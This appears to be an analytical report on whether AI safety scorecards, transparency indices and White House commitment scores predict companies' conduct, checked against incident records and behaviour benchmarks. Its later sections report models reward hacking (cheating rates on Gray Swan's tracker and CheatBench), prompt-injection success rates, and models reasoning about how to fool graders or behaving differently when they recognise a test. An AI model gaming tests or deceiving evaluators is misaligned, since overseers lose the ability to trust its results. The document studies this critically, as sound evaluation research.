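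SaferAI publishes the reasons for its scores, so outsiders can check them for favouritism. It gave G42 90% on outside audits because G42 promised annual audits "to verify compliance with the Framework" and outside advice on its assessments. Anthropic also promised to consult outside experts, but it got 75% because its reviews covered only compliance with procedure. The same criticism seems to apply to G42's promise, and SaferAI did make it when scoring G42's internal audits, which got 25%. Still, 15 points on one criterion of average weight changes a total by about a quarter of a point, and G42 leads Meta by about three points, so SaferAI would have had to be lenient on many criteria to put G42 in third place.

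The conflict of interest also affects SaferAI's claim that companies could easily do better. A company could score 54% by copying its competitors' best answers, which SaferAI takes as evidence that such commitments are feasible. But some of those answers come from G42, which may have made some of its commitments because SaferAI suggested them. SaferAI acknowledges that companies with less advanced models may find it easier to make commitments because they face less pressure to carry them out.

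Someone with no connection to either organisation could easily remedy this by scoring G42's framework again, because the framework and the rubric are both public.

### Promises kept and broken

SaferAI's scores assume that companies do what their frameworks describe. Some of what has happened since gives outsiders a chance to test that.

xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, although its framework at the time committed it to sharing the results of its safety tests. The draft framework had also set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and the final version, published that August, left the thresholds out. The final version still got 75% for public disclosure of risks, the joint highest score of the twelve. SaferAI scores the document as written, so a company's failure to honour an earlier version costs it nothing.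 Its overall verdict on xAI was harsher and fits the company's conduct better, since xAI's 5% for risk treatment was the lowest of all.

SaferAI's method is better at catching promises that companies withdraw in writing. xAI's February 2025 draft promised that outside testers would try to break its safeguards, but the August version said only that xAI "may" give them certain documents. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function" and no longer gave a doubling in the pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous speed-up. SaferAI marked both companies down, though it cannot tell whether either also changed what its staff do.

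Anthropic has kept one of its promises and withdrawn another. Its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, defined capability levels and the protections each required. Anthropic's announcement of the new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that the company activated its third level of protections for the relevant models in May 2025 and has been improving them since. It also reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted somewhat similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one.

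The old policy also contained a commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The version it released in February 2026 removed the promise to pause whether or not competitors did the same. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every developer should have to do. The blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that "nothing in RSP v3 is a commitment". That goes further than the institute's assessment, which credits the company with commitments to third-party audits. SaferAI criticised the removal of the pause commitment less than the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind, because Anthropic published its reasons at length.

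By July 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own, as Anthropic had, according to the Future of Life Institute. In some cases they made the promises depend on what competitors do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive have since voiced support for a pause, but only if rival companies in several countries pause at the same time. Axios described the voluntary system as eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

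SaferAI's published quotes were a better warning that companies would weaken their pause promises than its total scores were. The version of Anthropic's policy that it scored already said the company might lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. Google DeepMind and Meta had also defined some risks relative to what other companies' models could do. So three of the four companies that weakened their pause promises already had public clauses about competitors. These clauses don't clearly predict the weakening, because the institute may have counted some of them as the weakening itself.

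Counting abandoned pledges would make SaferAI's ranking look upside down. Of the five companies that both SaferAI and the institute rated, the four that SaferAI ranked highest all weakened their promises to pause. xAI, which ranked lowest, is not among them, but it scored only 10% for its rules on when to stop or release a model, so it had less to withdraw. A fairer test would be the share of promises each company kept, among those that have come due.

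The institute's own grades barely reflected the retreat. Between December 2025 and July 2026, its experts raised Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks from C+ to B- and Meta's from D+ to C-, left OpenAI's at C+, and lowered Google DeepMind's from C+ to C. Some of the same experts complained of a "moving goalpost". Evidently, a company that drops its most important promise can regain the lost marks by writing a longer and more detailed framework.

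California's SB 53 may now push companies to promise less. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company can reduce its risk of a fine by changing "will" to "may" in its framework. SaferAI would then lower the company's score, even if nothing else at the company had changed.

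## Transparency scores and the White House commitments as evidence of conduct

SaferAI's ratings depend on what companies promise, while two other projects look at what companies show the public. One counts the facts that developers disclose about their models, and the other looks for public proof that companies kept their 2023 promises to the White House. Both measure openness fairly well but are much weaker evidence of conduct, because a company may take precautions it keeps secret, or describe its practices in full and still be careless.

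### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Foundation models are large general-purpose AI models that companies build other products on. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have scored the developers of these models on transparency three times since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* uses 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company's score is the number it satisfies. Thirty-four cover what went into the company's flagship model, such as training data, computing power and energy. Thirty cover the model itself, including its risks, and 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

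Most of the indicators give companies credit for disclosing information, whatever it shows. A company gets the point for energy use by publishing the figure, however large. A few indicators also require the company to have done something. The point for risk evaluation, for example, goes only to companies that tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Of the 13 companies, only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned it. A company that ran the tests but kept the results private would not get the point.

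The researchers asked 23 companies to report on all 100 indicators, and seven did. The researchers wrote the reports themselves for six others they considered important, using company websites, technical papers and regulatory filings. Every company then had a week to respond to its provisional score. The responses raised scores by 9.7 points on average, almost a quarter of the final average.

| Company | 2024 score | 2025 score | Who wrote the 2025 report |
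|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | Researchers |
| Google | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 | Researchers |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | – | 26 | Researchers |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | – | 14 | Researchers |
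| xAI | – | 14 | Researchers |

IBM's 95 is the highest score in any edition. The top three companies all sell mainly to businesses, and the researchers suggest that business customers want to know more about a model before they build on it. That would give these companies a commercial reason to disclose more, whether or not their models are safer.

In December 2025, the month the transparency scores came out, the Future of Life Institute graded seven of the scored companies, but none of the three with the highest transparency scores. The two rankings of those seven have a rank correlation of 0.71, slightly short of conventional statistical significance. The rankings should agree somewhat anyway, because the institute also gives credit for disclosure.

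### Companies that write their own reports

The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. One reason for the gap is that a company can release new information in its report, which no outside search could have found. This matters most for the indicators on data and computing power. For 59% of those, only companies that wrote their own reports scored a point, compared with about 20% of the other indicators.

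Companies that agree to write a report may also be more open to begin with. The researchers tested this with six indicators that anyone can check, such as whether the company has released the model's weights. Companies that wrote reports satisfied 4.6 of the six on average, compared with 3.5 for the others. This gap is much smaller than the one in total scores.

The comparison also depends heavily on IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. The other four companies that wrote their own reports averaged 36.5, and Anthropic scored higher than all four without writing one, although its staff responded to the provisional score. As in the Future of Life Institute's survey, companies that took part tended to score higher, but an outsider cannot tell how much of the difference is due to participation.

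### How much of the decline was real

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) takes its title from the fall in the average score, from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025. Most of the fall came from scoring different companies. The nine companies in both editions fell only about 6 points on average, from 55 to 49. The four newcomers averaged 21.5, while the five companies that dropped out had averaged about 63 the year before.

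Harder indicators could explain some of the remaining 6 points. The researchers kept nine of the 100 indicators the same, added 55 new ones, and rewrote, split or merged the other 36, often to make them stricter. For example, a company could earn a point in 2024 for any clear description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model for.

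Anthropic and Mistral also stopped writing their own reports between the two editions, and Mistral's score fell by 37 points, more than any other company's. The seven companies that wrote their own reports both times lost less than 2 points on average, but large gains by IBM (31 points) and Writer (16) raised that average. The other five all lost points, and the median change was a loss of 6.

The best evidence of a real decline is that some companies stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model, and stopped disclosing which behaviours it allows and forbids. Companies also became less willing to take part. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies contacted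 by the researchers wrote reports, compared with 7 of 23 in 2025.

Some companies, notably Meta and OpenAI, did become more secretive, but the 17-point fall in scores greatly exaggerates the change across the industry. The rise from 37 to 58 the year before was also misleading. In 2024 the researchers started asking companies for reports instead of relying on their own searches, and each company released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators in response.

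Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's home page, lists no edition after December 2025. If the next edition keeps the 2025 indicators, its scores will be much more directly comparable with the 2025 scores.

### The White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments about AI, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised to:

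- attack their own models to find weaknesses, known as red-teaming
- share information about risks with each other and with governments
- protect their models' weights from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- label images and sound made by AI
- publish reports on what their models can do and on their safety
- do research on risks to society
- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

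Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the wording of these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They scored all 16 companies using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and news reports so that each company would control its own score.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). These six companies were the only members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time, and they averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies.

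Part of this result is circular, because two of the 30 indicators, both about sharing information, gave members a point for belonging to the forum. Without those two, the lowest-scoring member would have 64% and IBM, the highest-scoring non-member, would have 54%, so the members would still take the top six places. The members may keep their promises better than other companies, or they may have more staff to write about what they do.

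Companies that score high here don't tend to score high for transparency. Six companies appear in both studies, and their two rankings have a correlation of about −0.26. IBM, which ranks first for transparency and last of the six here, causes most of the disagreement, but the correlation is only 0.31 without it. The studies share two authors and both score public disclosures, so the rankings most likely differ because the studies cover different subjects. OpenAI, for example, published a lot about its red-teaming and almost nothing about its training data. A company's openness about one subject is therefore a poor guide to its openness about another, and probably a worse guide to its conduct.

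The scores for the commitments were also harder to assign. Two of the authors scored everything separately and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, compared with 89.4% for the transparency index. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for agreement due to chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. About 53% of the final scores were yes, and two people who said yes at random that often would agree about 50% of the time. With observed agreement of 75.6%, kappa is roughly (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) = 0.51. The same calculation gives about 0.78 for the transparency index.

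Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the promises. Companies promised to protect children, for example, without specifying how. Meta got the point because it works with two child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting the sexual exploitation of children there. Awarded points, like withheld ones, can therefore be misleading.

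Companies received some points without having to do anything. The average score for labelling AI-made images and sound was 92%, partly because companies whose flagship models make neither automatically got full marks.

The commitment to publish reports gives the best evidence of conduct, because a company that promised to publish and didn't has broken its promise. Only five of the 16 companies earned the point for reporting safety evaluations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Some of the others had published safety tests, but Wang and colleagues judged them too narrow. IBM and Microsoft, for example, left out tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

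For the other seven commitments, the companies promised to act but not to publish proof that they had. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that companies that make such prominent promises should expect the public to judge them on public evidence. That is a reasonable standard of accountability, but a company that fails it may still have kept its promises.

### When silence scores zero

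Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at 0%. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Wang and colleagues looked for secure storage of the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and a rule limiting access to staff who need the weights.

Those headline figures include a zero for Palantir. In the detailed scores, Palantir gets full marks on the grounds that it doesn't develop advanced models, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero. Without Palantir, the average is 18%.

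The zeros establish little, because IBM, Cohere and Meta each got one on quite different evidence. IBM sells security services of this kind but doesn't clearly state that it uses them to protect its own models. Cohere limits access to its cloud systems to employees who need it, but doesn't mention weights. Meta announced that it intended to detect insider threats but gave no evidence that it had begun.

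Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, show the problem more clearly. Alder has an excellent programme for detecting insider threats, which its security staff insist on keeping secret, while Birch has no programme. Neither publishes anything on the subject, so both score zero and readers can't tell them apart by their scores.

How much an outsider can infer from a zero depends on how often companies with a programme disclose it. Suppose half of all companies have a programme and none falsely claims to have one.

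| Companies with a programme that disclose it | All companies that score a point | Chance that a company scoring zero has a programme |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 47% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% |
| 90% | 45% | 9% |

Before seeing the scores, an outsider would put the chance that Birch has a programme at 50%. If only a tenth of the companies with programmes disclose them, Birch's score of zero lowers that chance to 47%. If nine-tenths disclose them, the chance falls to 9%, so the zero is good evidence that Birch has no programme.

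In the actual study, only Anthropic earned the insider-threat point with published evidence. The other companies may lack such programmes or may not have disclosed them. Zeros on the other two indicators are ambiguous in the same way, so the 18% average for weight security is a minimum. If every company that scored zero had the practices but, like Alder, hadn't published them, the true figure would be 100%.

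Later evidence suggests that some companies scored zero because they had not disclosed their practices. In 2025, the transparency index team asked companies about protecting model weights, and eight of the 13 disclosed enough to earn the point. The team attributes some of the improvement to its own questions, which prompted new disclosures. However, the two studies cover different companies and use different standards, and some companies may have improved their security in the meantime.

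Zeros can also result from an incomplete search, when a company has published the information but nobody found it. For the six companies that didn't write their own reports, the transparency researchers also had an AI agent look for evidence. On average, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information the researchers had found on eight.

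For some indicators, a missing answer can't be due to neglect. For example, every developer used some amount of computing power, so one that doesn't publish the figure is either keeping it secret or never recorded it. Anthropic's entry describes the information as proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators, and Google argues that publishing its computing figures would help competitors and attackers work out how it builds its models. Companies satisfied 27% of the indicators on data, computing power and other inputs, compared with 48% of the rest, so secrecy probably accounts for much of the low average.

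### Why good security can mean less disclosure

Some security measures work better if attackers don't know about them. An employee who knows which downloads trigger an alert can copy a model's weights slowly enough to avoid it. A company that takes theft seriously may therefore publish less about its defences than one that doesn't, and scores that count disclosures would then favour the less careful company.

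Suppose half of all companies have strong security programmes and half have token ones, and a company earns a point for making its programme public. If 20% of the strong programmes and 60% of the token ones are public, companies with token programmes earn three-quarters of the points. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a point for security need not be even weak evidence of good security.

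Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness about protecting weights could undermine the protection, but argue that companies could disclose more without much risk, since at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators. The transparency researchers agree, and note that Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information, both disclosed enough to earn the point for protecting weights. This is a good argument for publishing a general description, such as the fact that an insider-threat programme exists. But a company with only a token programme could earn credit by publishing the same description.

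### Laws that require disclosure

If a law requires every company to publish the same document, a missing document means the company either doesn't have it or is breaking the law. In the table above, such a law pushes the share of companies that disclose towards 100%, which makes a zero informative. Bank researchers had this advantage with the Call Report.

The nearest equivalent for AI is the European Union's AI Act, which requires every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training data, using an official template. The rules took effect on August 2, 2025, with penalties from August 2, 2026. The transparency researchers designed their data indicators to match the template, so the next edition should show whether the law is working. In 2025, companies satisfied only 15% of the indicators on the size, content and availability of their training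 data.

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. When the researchers finished the 2025 index, seven of its 13 companies had signed the whole code and xAI had signed part of it. AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and Meta had not signed. The code encourages companies to consider publishing the documents it calls for but doesn't require it, so it will help outsiders less than the training-data rule.

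Companies that had signed at least part of the code scored 11 points higher for transparency than the others, or 4 points higher when IBM is excluded. The researchers don't think the code caused the difference, because it came out after scoring had begun. One of them, Rishi Bommasani, also helped to write the code.

California's SB 53 covers safety more directly. It requires large developers of advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new model, and to tell the state about serious incidents, with fines for those that don't. A rater could therefore treat a missing safety document as a failure with much more confidence than Wang and colleagues could.

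Neither set of scores can show what companies have filed under these laws. Wang and colleagues collected nothing published after 2024, and the transparency researchers finished scoring in 2025, before any company could be penalised under the EU rules. For the EU code, the transparency researchers recorded which companies had signed, but a signature is a promise to comply rather than a filing. To find out whether the laws have made missing data less selective, someone would have to list what each company has published under each law and compare the companies that were open beforehand with those that weren't. If the laws work, companies such as xAI and Midjourney should show the largest increases in disclosure.

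Disclosure laws will probably reveal least about the security of model weights, because governments also have good reasons to keep those details private. Telling Alder from Birch will still require someone with confidential access, such as the auditors that California has begun to regulate.

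## Incident records and behaviour tests as outcomes to predict

Disclosure scores don't show whether a company that looks careful actually is. Outsiders can check by comparing ratings with incident databases and with tests of how released models behave, though either comparison could make an accurate rating look wrong.

### What counts as an incident

Volunteers and editors build the AI Incident Database mostly from news reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them in October 2025. The database accepts alleged harms and near misses, while other bodies define an incident more narrowly. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions.

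| Who defines it | Harm that has happened | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Yes, even if only alleged | Yes |
| OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act ("serious incident") | Only grave cases, such as a death | No |
| California's SB 53 ("critical safety incident") | Only grave cases | Only if a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk |

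The definition of an incident affects which ratings look accurate. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A rater who correctly marked a company down for poor security might therefore find no incident to confirm the grade, even after thieves copied the weights.

Sidhu and colleagues also point out that nobody has settled how to count repeated failures. If a chatbot gives the same dangerous advice to 10,000 people, that could count as one incident or 10,000. Counting it once would make the chatbot's developer look safer than a company with three trivial faults.

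### Why counts are not rates

Abraham and colleagues explain that a count from a voluntary database mixes three things:

recorded incidents = true rate × exposure × share of incidents recorded

Exposure is how much people use the system. Here is an example with two invented companies, Larch and Rowan.

| | Larch | Rowan |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 30 | 6 |
| Users | 1 billion | 50 million |
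| Recorded incidents per billion users | 30 | 120 |
| Share of incidents recorded | 10% | 60% |
| True incidents per billion users | 300 | 200 |

Larch has five times as many recorded incidents as Rowan, but Rowan has four times as many per user. Rowan investigates complaints and publishes what it finds, so most of its incidents reach the database, while most of Larch's don't. After correcting for this difference in reporting, Rowan is the safer company.

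In practice nobody knows the shares in the fourth row. The rates are also uncertain because the counts are small. Even if the database recorded everything, six incidents among 50 million users would be consistent with a true rate of about 44 to 261 per billion users. The number of users is also a crude measure of exposure, since someone who asks for a recipe once a month counts the same as someone who runs AI agents all day.

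In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) studied 480 incidents in the database from 2020 to 2026. Internal monitoring detected only 24 of them (5%), and the rest came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators or court cases. Mumtaz and colleagues think the database probably misses problems that companies caught and fixed before anyone else noticed. So a company can have a clean record because its monitoring is excellent or because nobody is looking for problems.

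The most striking result is that 87.5% of the internally detected incidents at least partly met the EU AI Act's monitoring rule, compared with 5.3% of the others. But the coding scheme used the way an incident was detected as part of the evidence of monitoring, so incidents that companies found themselves were likely to pass. Because of this criterion contamination, the gap provides little evidence about whether monitoring improves anything else.

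### An incident rate for the whole industry

Road-safety researchers divide deaths by miles driven. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to calculate a similar rate for AI from public data. They could not calculate an absolute rate, so they asked whether incidents were growing faster or slower than use.

Their incident index is the average of four series, each measured relative to its 2023 level:

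- entries in the AI Incident Database that involve generative or other advanced AI
- OpenAI's figures on complaints and content moderation in the EU, and on the material it reported to NCMEC, the US centre for missing and exploited children
- Anthropic's figures on the accounts it banned and the material it reported to NCMEC
- lawsuits over generative AI, of which they counted 173 filed between 2023 and 2025.

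The usage index averages Gemini's monthly users, ChatGPT's weekly users and daily messages, the number of tokens (chunks of text) that AI services process, and what businesses spend on access to models. Trout and colleagues count business spending twice because the other four series mostly reflect consumers.

By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 times its 2023 level and the usage index 19.26 times. The ratio of incidents to usage had therefore fallen to about 20% of its 2023 value (3.77 / 19.26). When Trout and colleagues recalculated this figure leaving out each series in turn, it stayed between 11% and 31%. When they left out two series at a time, the ratio fell in 44 of the 45 combinations. In the exception, they left out both the database and the lawsuits, so the incident index was based only on company disclosures, which mostly lack figures for 2023.

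These checks can't detect a bias that all four series share. Trout and colleagues suspect that the database increasingly misses incidents, because a chatbot's mistake is no longer news. If the share of incidents recorded had fallen to a fifth of its 2023 level in all four series, that alone would explain the whole decline, without any improvement in safety. Counts of banned accounts and deleted posts are biased in the opposite direction, because they include harms that the companies prevented and rise as detection improves.

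Trout and colleagues acknowledge that they have only three yearly figures, too few to establish a statistical trend. They describe the validity of the incident index, which combines actual harms, attempted misuse and unproven legal claims, as weak. They also note that most of the usage data come from consumers, although the report is about business use. They conclude only that use is growing much faster than incidents.

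The index covers the whole industry, so it can't be used to test a rating of one company. Trout and colleagues could make only one comparison within a single company, between OpenAI's moderation figures and ChatGPT's messages from 2024 to 2025. The moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and messages 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation to messages fell by about an eighth. Trout and colleagues think better detection may be hiding a larger improvement. A similar calculation for several companies would need each to publish its usage in the same units, and the index has to mix Google's monthly users with OpenAI's weekly ones.

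### Estimating unseen incidents

Health agencies also work with late and incomplete reports, and Abraham and colleagues adapted the agencies' methods to AI. They first correct for delay. If past cases suggest that a quarter of incidents are reported within a month, five reported incidents from last month imply a total of about 20. They then divide by a measure of exposure and remove the effect of media attention, which they estimate from Google searches. Finally, they assign each type of harm to one of six phases, from no recorded cases, through rapid growth, to rare and under control.

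The delay correction estimates only the incidents that someone will eventually report. It doesn't account for incidents that never become public, which are the main problem when comparing companies.

Abraham and colleagues tested the method on self-driving cars because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Monthly incident counts in the AI Incident Database had a correlation of only 0.12 with collisions reported to the state. The phases calculated from the two sources matched in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was therefore 0.06, compared with about 0.51 for the two people who scored the White House commitments.

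The test is probably somewhat unfair to the database, because its self-driving incidents include some from outside California and some involving Teslas, which need a human supervisor. Still, the two sources differ so much that a ranking of companies by database entries would deserve little trust.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should decide the phases, using the data as one input. They could see when Waymo's cars arrived in California and when Cruise joined and withdrew by reading the reports. They acknowledge that these events changed how many cars were on the road, not how safe each car was.

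The California data offer the more useful lesson for ratings. Like the Call Report, they give outsiders the same figures for every company, including the mileage needed to calculate a rate. Abraham and colleagues know of nothing comparable elsewhere in AI.

### Gray Swan's cheating test

A tester who runs a model directly doesn't rely on others to report what happened. In early December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which brings together 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives most of the rates below, and the rate for Gemini 4 Neon comes from the tracker itself. The last column is each company's score in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index.

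| Model | Company | Cheating rate across 25 scenarios | Company's index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | 2.28 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 2.66 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% | 2.01 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | 2.01 |

If Gray Swan had run each of the 25 scenarios once, a single cheat would have produced a rate of 4%, so it must have run them many times. Repetition makes the rates more precise but doesn't add new scenarios. A rate of 4.1% could mean that a model cheats nearly every time in one scenario and almost never in the other 24, or that it cheats occasionally in all of them.

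These results came out after the index's evidence cutoff, so they are a fair test of it. If Gemini 4 Neon represents Google DeepMind, the two rankings differ only in the order of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the rank correlation is 0.80. If Gemini 3.8 Flash represents the company instead, it falls behind xAI and the correlation is 0.60. Four companies are too few for either correlation to be statistically significant.

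The choice of model matters so much because the cheating rates of Google's two models are 54.8 percentage points apart. When Gemini 4 Neon represents Google, that is more than the largest gap between any two of the four companies, which is 50.1 points between OpenAI and xAI. A rating covers a company's policies and habits, which both Gemini models presumably share. The cheating rate is measured on one version of one model, so even a perfect rating of Google DeepMind could not predict both rates.

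Turning model results into a company outcome requires a rule. One option is to weight each model by its usage. If nine-tenths of Google's usage were on the Flash model and the rest on Neon, its rate would be 57%, and with the proportions reversed it would be 13%. Other options are to use the result for the newest model or for the worst one still on sale. Any of these is defensible, but a researcher who chooses after seeing the results can make the index look better or worse.

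The ranking also depends on the test. Gray Swan's tests include prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Google's models did best, with attackers compromising Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% within 15 attempts. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Nvidia helped to develop 12 of the tracker's benchmarks, so its poor result is some evidence that Gray Swan doesn't favour its partners.

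The nonprofit Center for AI Safety runs another cheating test, *CheatBench* (2026), which averages results across ten categories of task. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok. Both tests put Anthropic far ahead of xAI, but many of their other results differ. Gray Swan gave Opus 5.5 a rate of 4.1% and put OpenAI models in the top four places. Muse Spark came second on CheatBench, so any OpenAI model in that test must have cheated at least 39% of the time. The tests came out a few months apart and probably covered different model versions, which may explain part of the difference. Muse Spark's second place is hard to reconcile with Meta's D+ from the Future of Life Institute.

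### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

A benchmark score is a proxy, so checking it requires a separate measure of what it stands for. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) make this point about safety tests in *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies. A rising score shows that models are doing better on the test, but not whether they have become safer.

Safety benchmarks may partly measure general ability. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues argued in *Safetywashing* that many do, since their scores rose with models' performance on general capability tests. Companies could then present normal technical progress as progress on safety.

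Later evidence suggests that this depends on the benchmark. In spring 2025 nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models in a competition that Gray Swan organised and the UK AI Security Institute hosted. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that a model's security had little connection with its size or ability. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and fairly old model, was among the most robust. Ulurmak and Kurban compared ten models and could not tell whether ability was linked to resistance to attack, but the sample was small and 13 of the 70 figures behind the comparison were estimates.

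The possible link matters here because the largest American developers have both highly capable models and high ratings. Ability could therefore create a correlation between ratings and benchmark scores that has nothing to do with safety. The standard correction is a partial correlation:

partial correlation = (r_RB − r_RA × r_BA) / √((1 − r_RA²) × (1 − r_BA²))

Here R is the rating, B the benchmark score and A general ability, and each r is the correlation between the two variables in its subscript. The institute's index correlated at 0.67 with HELM Safety. If, for illustration, the index correlates at 0.8 with ability and HELM Safety at 0.7, the partial correlation is 0.11 / 0.43, or about 0.26. Most of the apparent agreement would then arise because more capable developers do well on both.

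Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between good models. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which showed high or very high saturation, meaning the leading models' scores had bunched together. They also cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without such estimates or tests, readers can't tell whether a gap such as the 3.3 points between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 would remain on a new set of scenarios.

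Attack success also depends on the number of attempts, and a motivated attacker will make more than one. In the 2025 competition, one attempt made a model break its rules in 20% to 60% of cases, and after ten attempts nearly every attack succeeded. Rates from tests that allow different numbers of attempts therefore can't be compared.

### When a model recognises a test

A test predicts behaviour in real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. OpenAI studied this by training models on invented documents that described what different parties wanted, including the grader. As reinforcement learning went on, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of other parties. When they chose between two parties other than the grader, training changed their choices much less. In tests of honesty, a model's behaviour depended on what it thought the grader rewarded.

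This makes a low cheating rate ambiguous, because the model may be honest or may have worked out that this particular grader rewards honesty. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute MIRI, reports that agents explicitly reason about how to fool graders, and sometimes cheat while referring to the instruction not to. *CheatBench* warns that a low score doesn't prove an agent is honest, only that it didn't take the opportunities the testers planted.

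A model that recognises a test might also treat the artificial puzzle as a game and behave worse than it would with a real customer, which would raise the measured rate. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, both emphasised that artificial stress tests don't necessarily reflect real use, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Anthropic also admitted that its setup might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, especially on tasks that used outside tools.

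Test results also depend on how the task is worded. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, an online post that tested OpenAI and Anthropic models on four scenarios, found that the results were highly sensitive to changes in the prompt. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control. If one company's customers routinely give such instructions and another's don't, a test with a single standard prompt will misjudge at least one of the companies.

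These effects could change how companies rank against each other, because there is no good reason to expect them to be the same size for every model. Training differs between companies, and a company that trains its models on tasks similar to a public test could improve its score without changing how the models behave elsewhere.

### The harms with no track record

AI scorecards focus most on catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a loss of control over an advanced system. Public records contain few or no such events. Bank supervisors had a milder version of this problem once bank failures became rare.

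Waiting for catastrophes would do little to show whether a rating is accurate. Suppose that a careless company has a 2% chance of causing one each year and a careful company 0.5%. Over ten years, there is about a 78% chance (0.98^10 × 0.995^10) that neither causes one, a 17% chance that only the careless company does, and a 4% chance that only the careful one does, which would make an accurate rating look wrong. Ten years is also a long time in AI. Trout and colleagues note that the length of tasks agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so loss data go out of date before insurers can use them.

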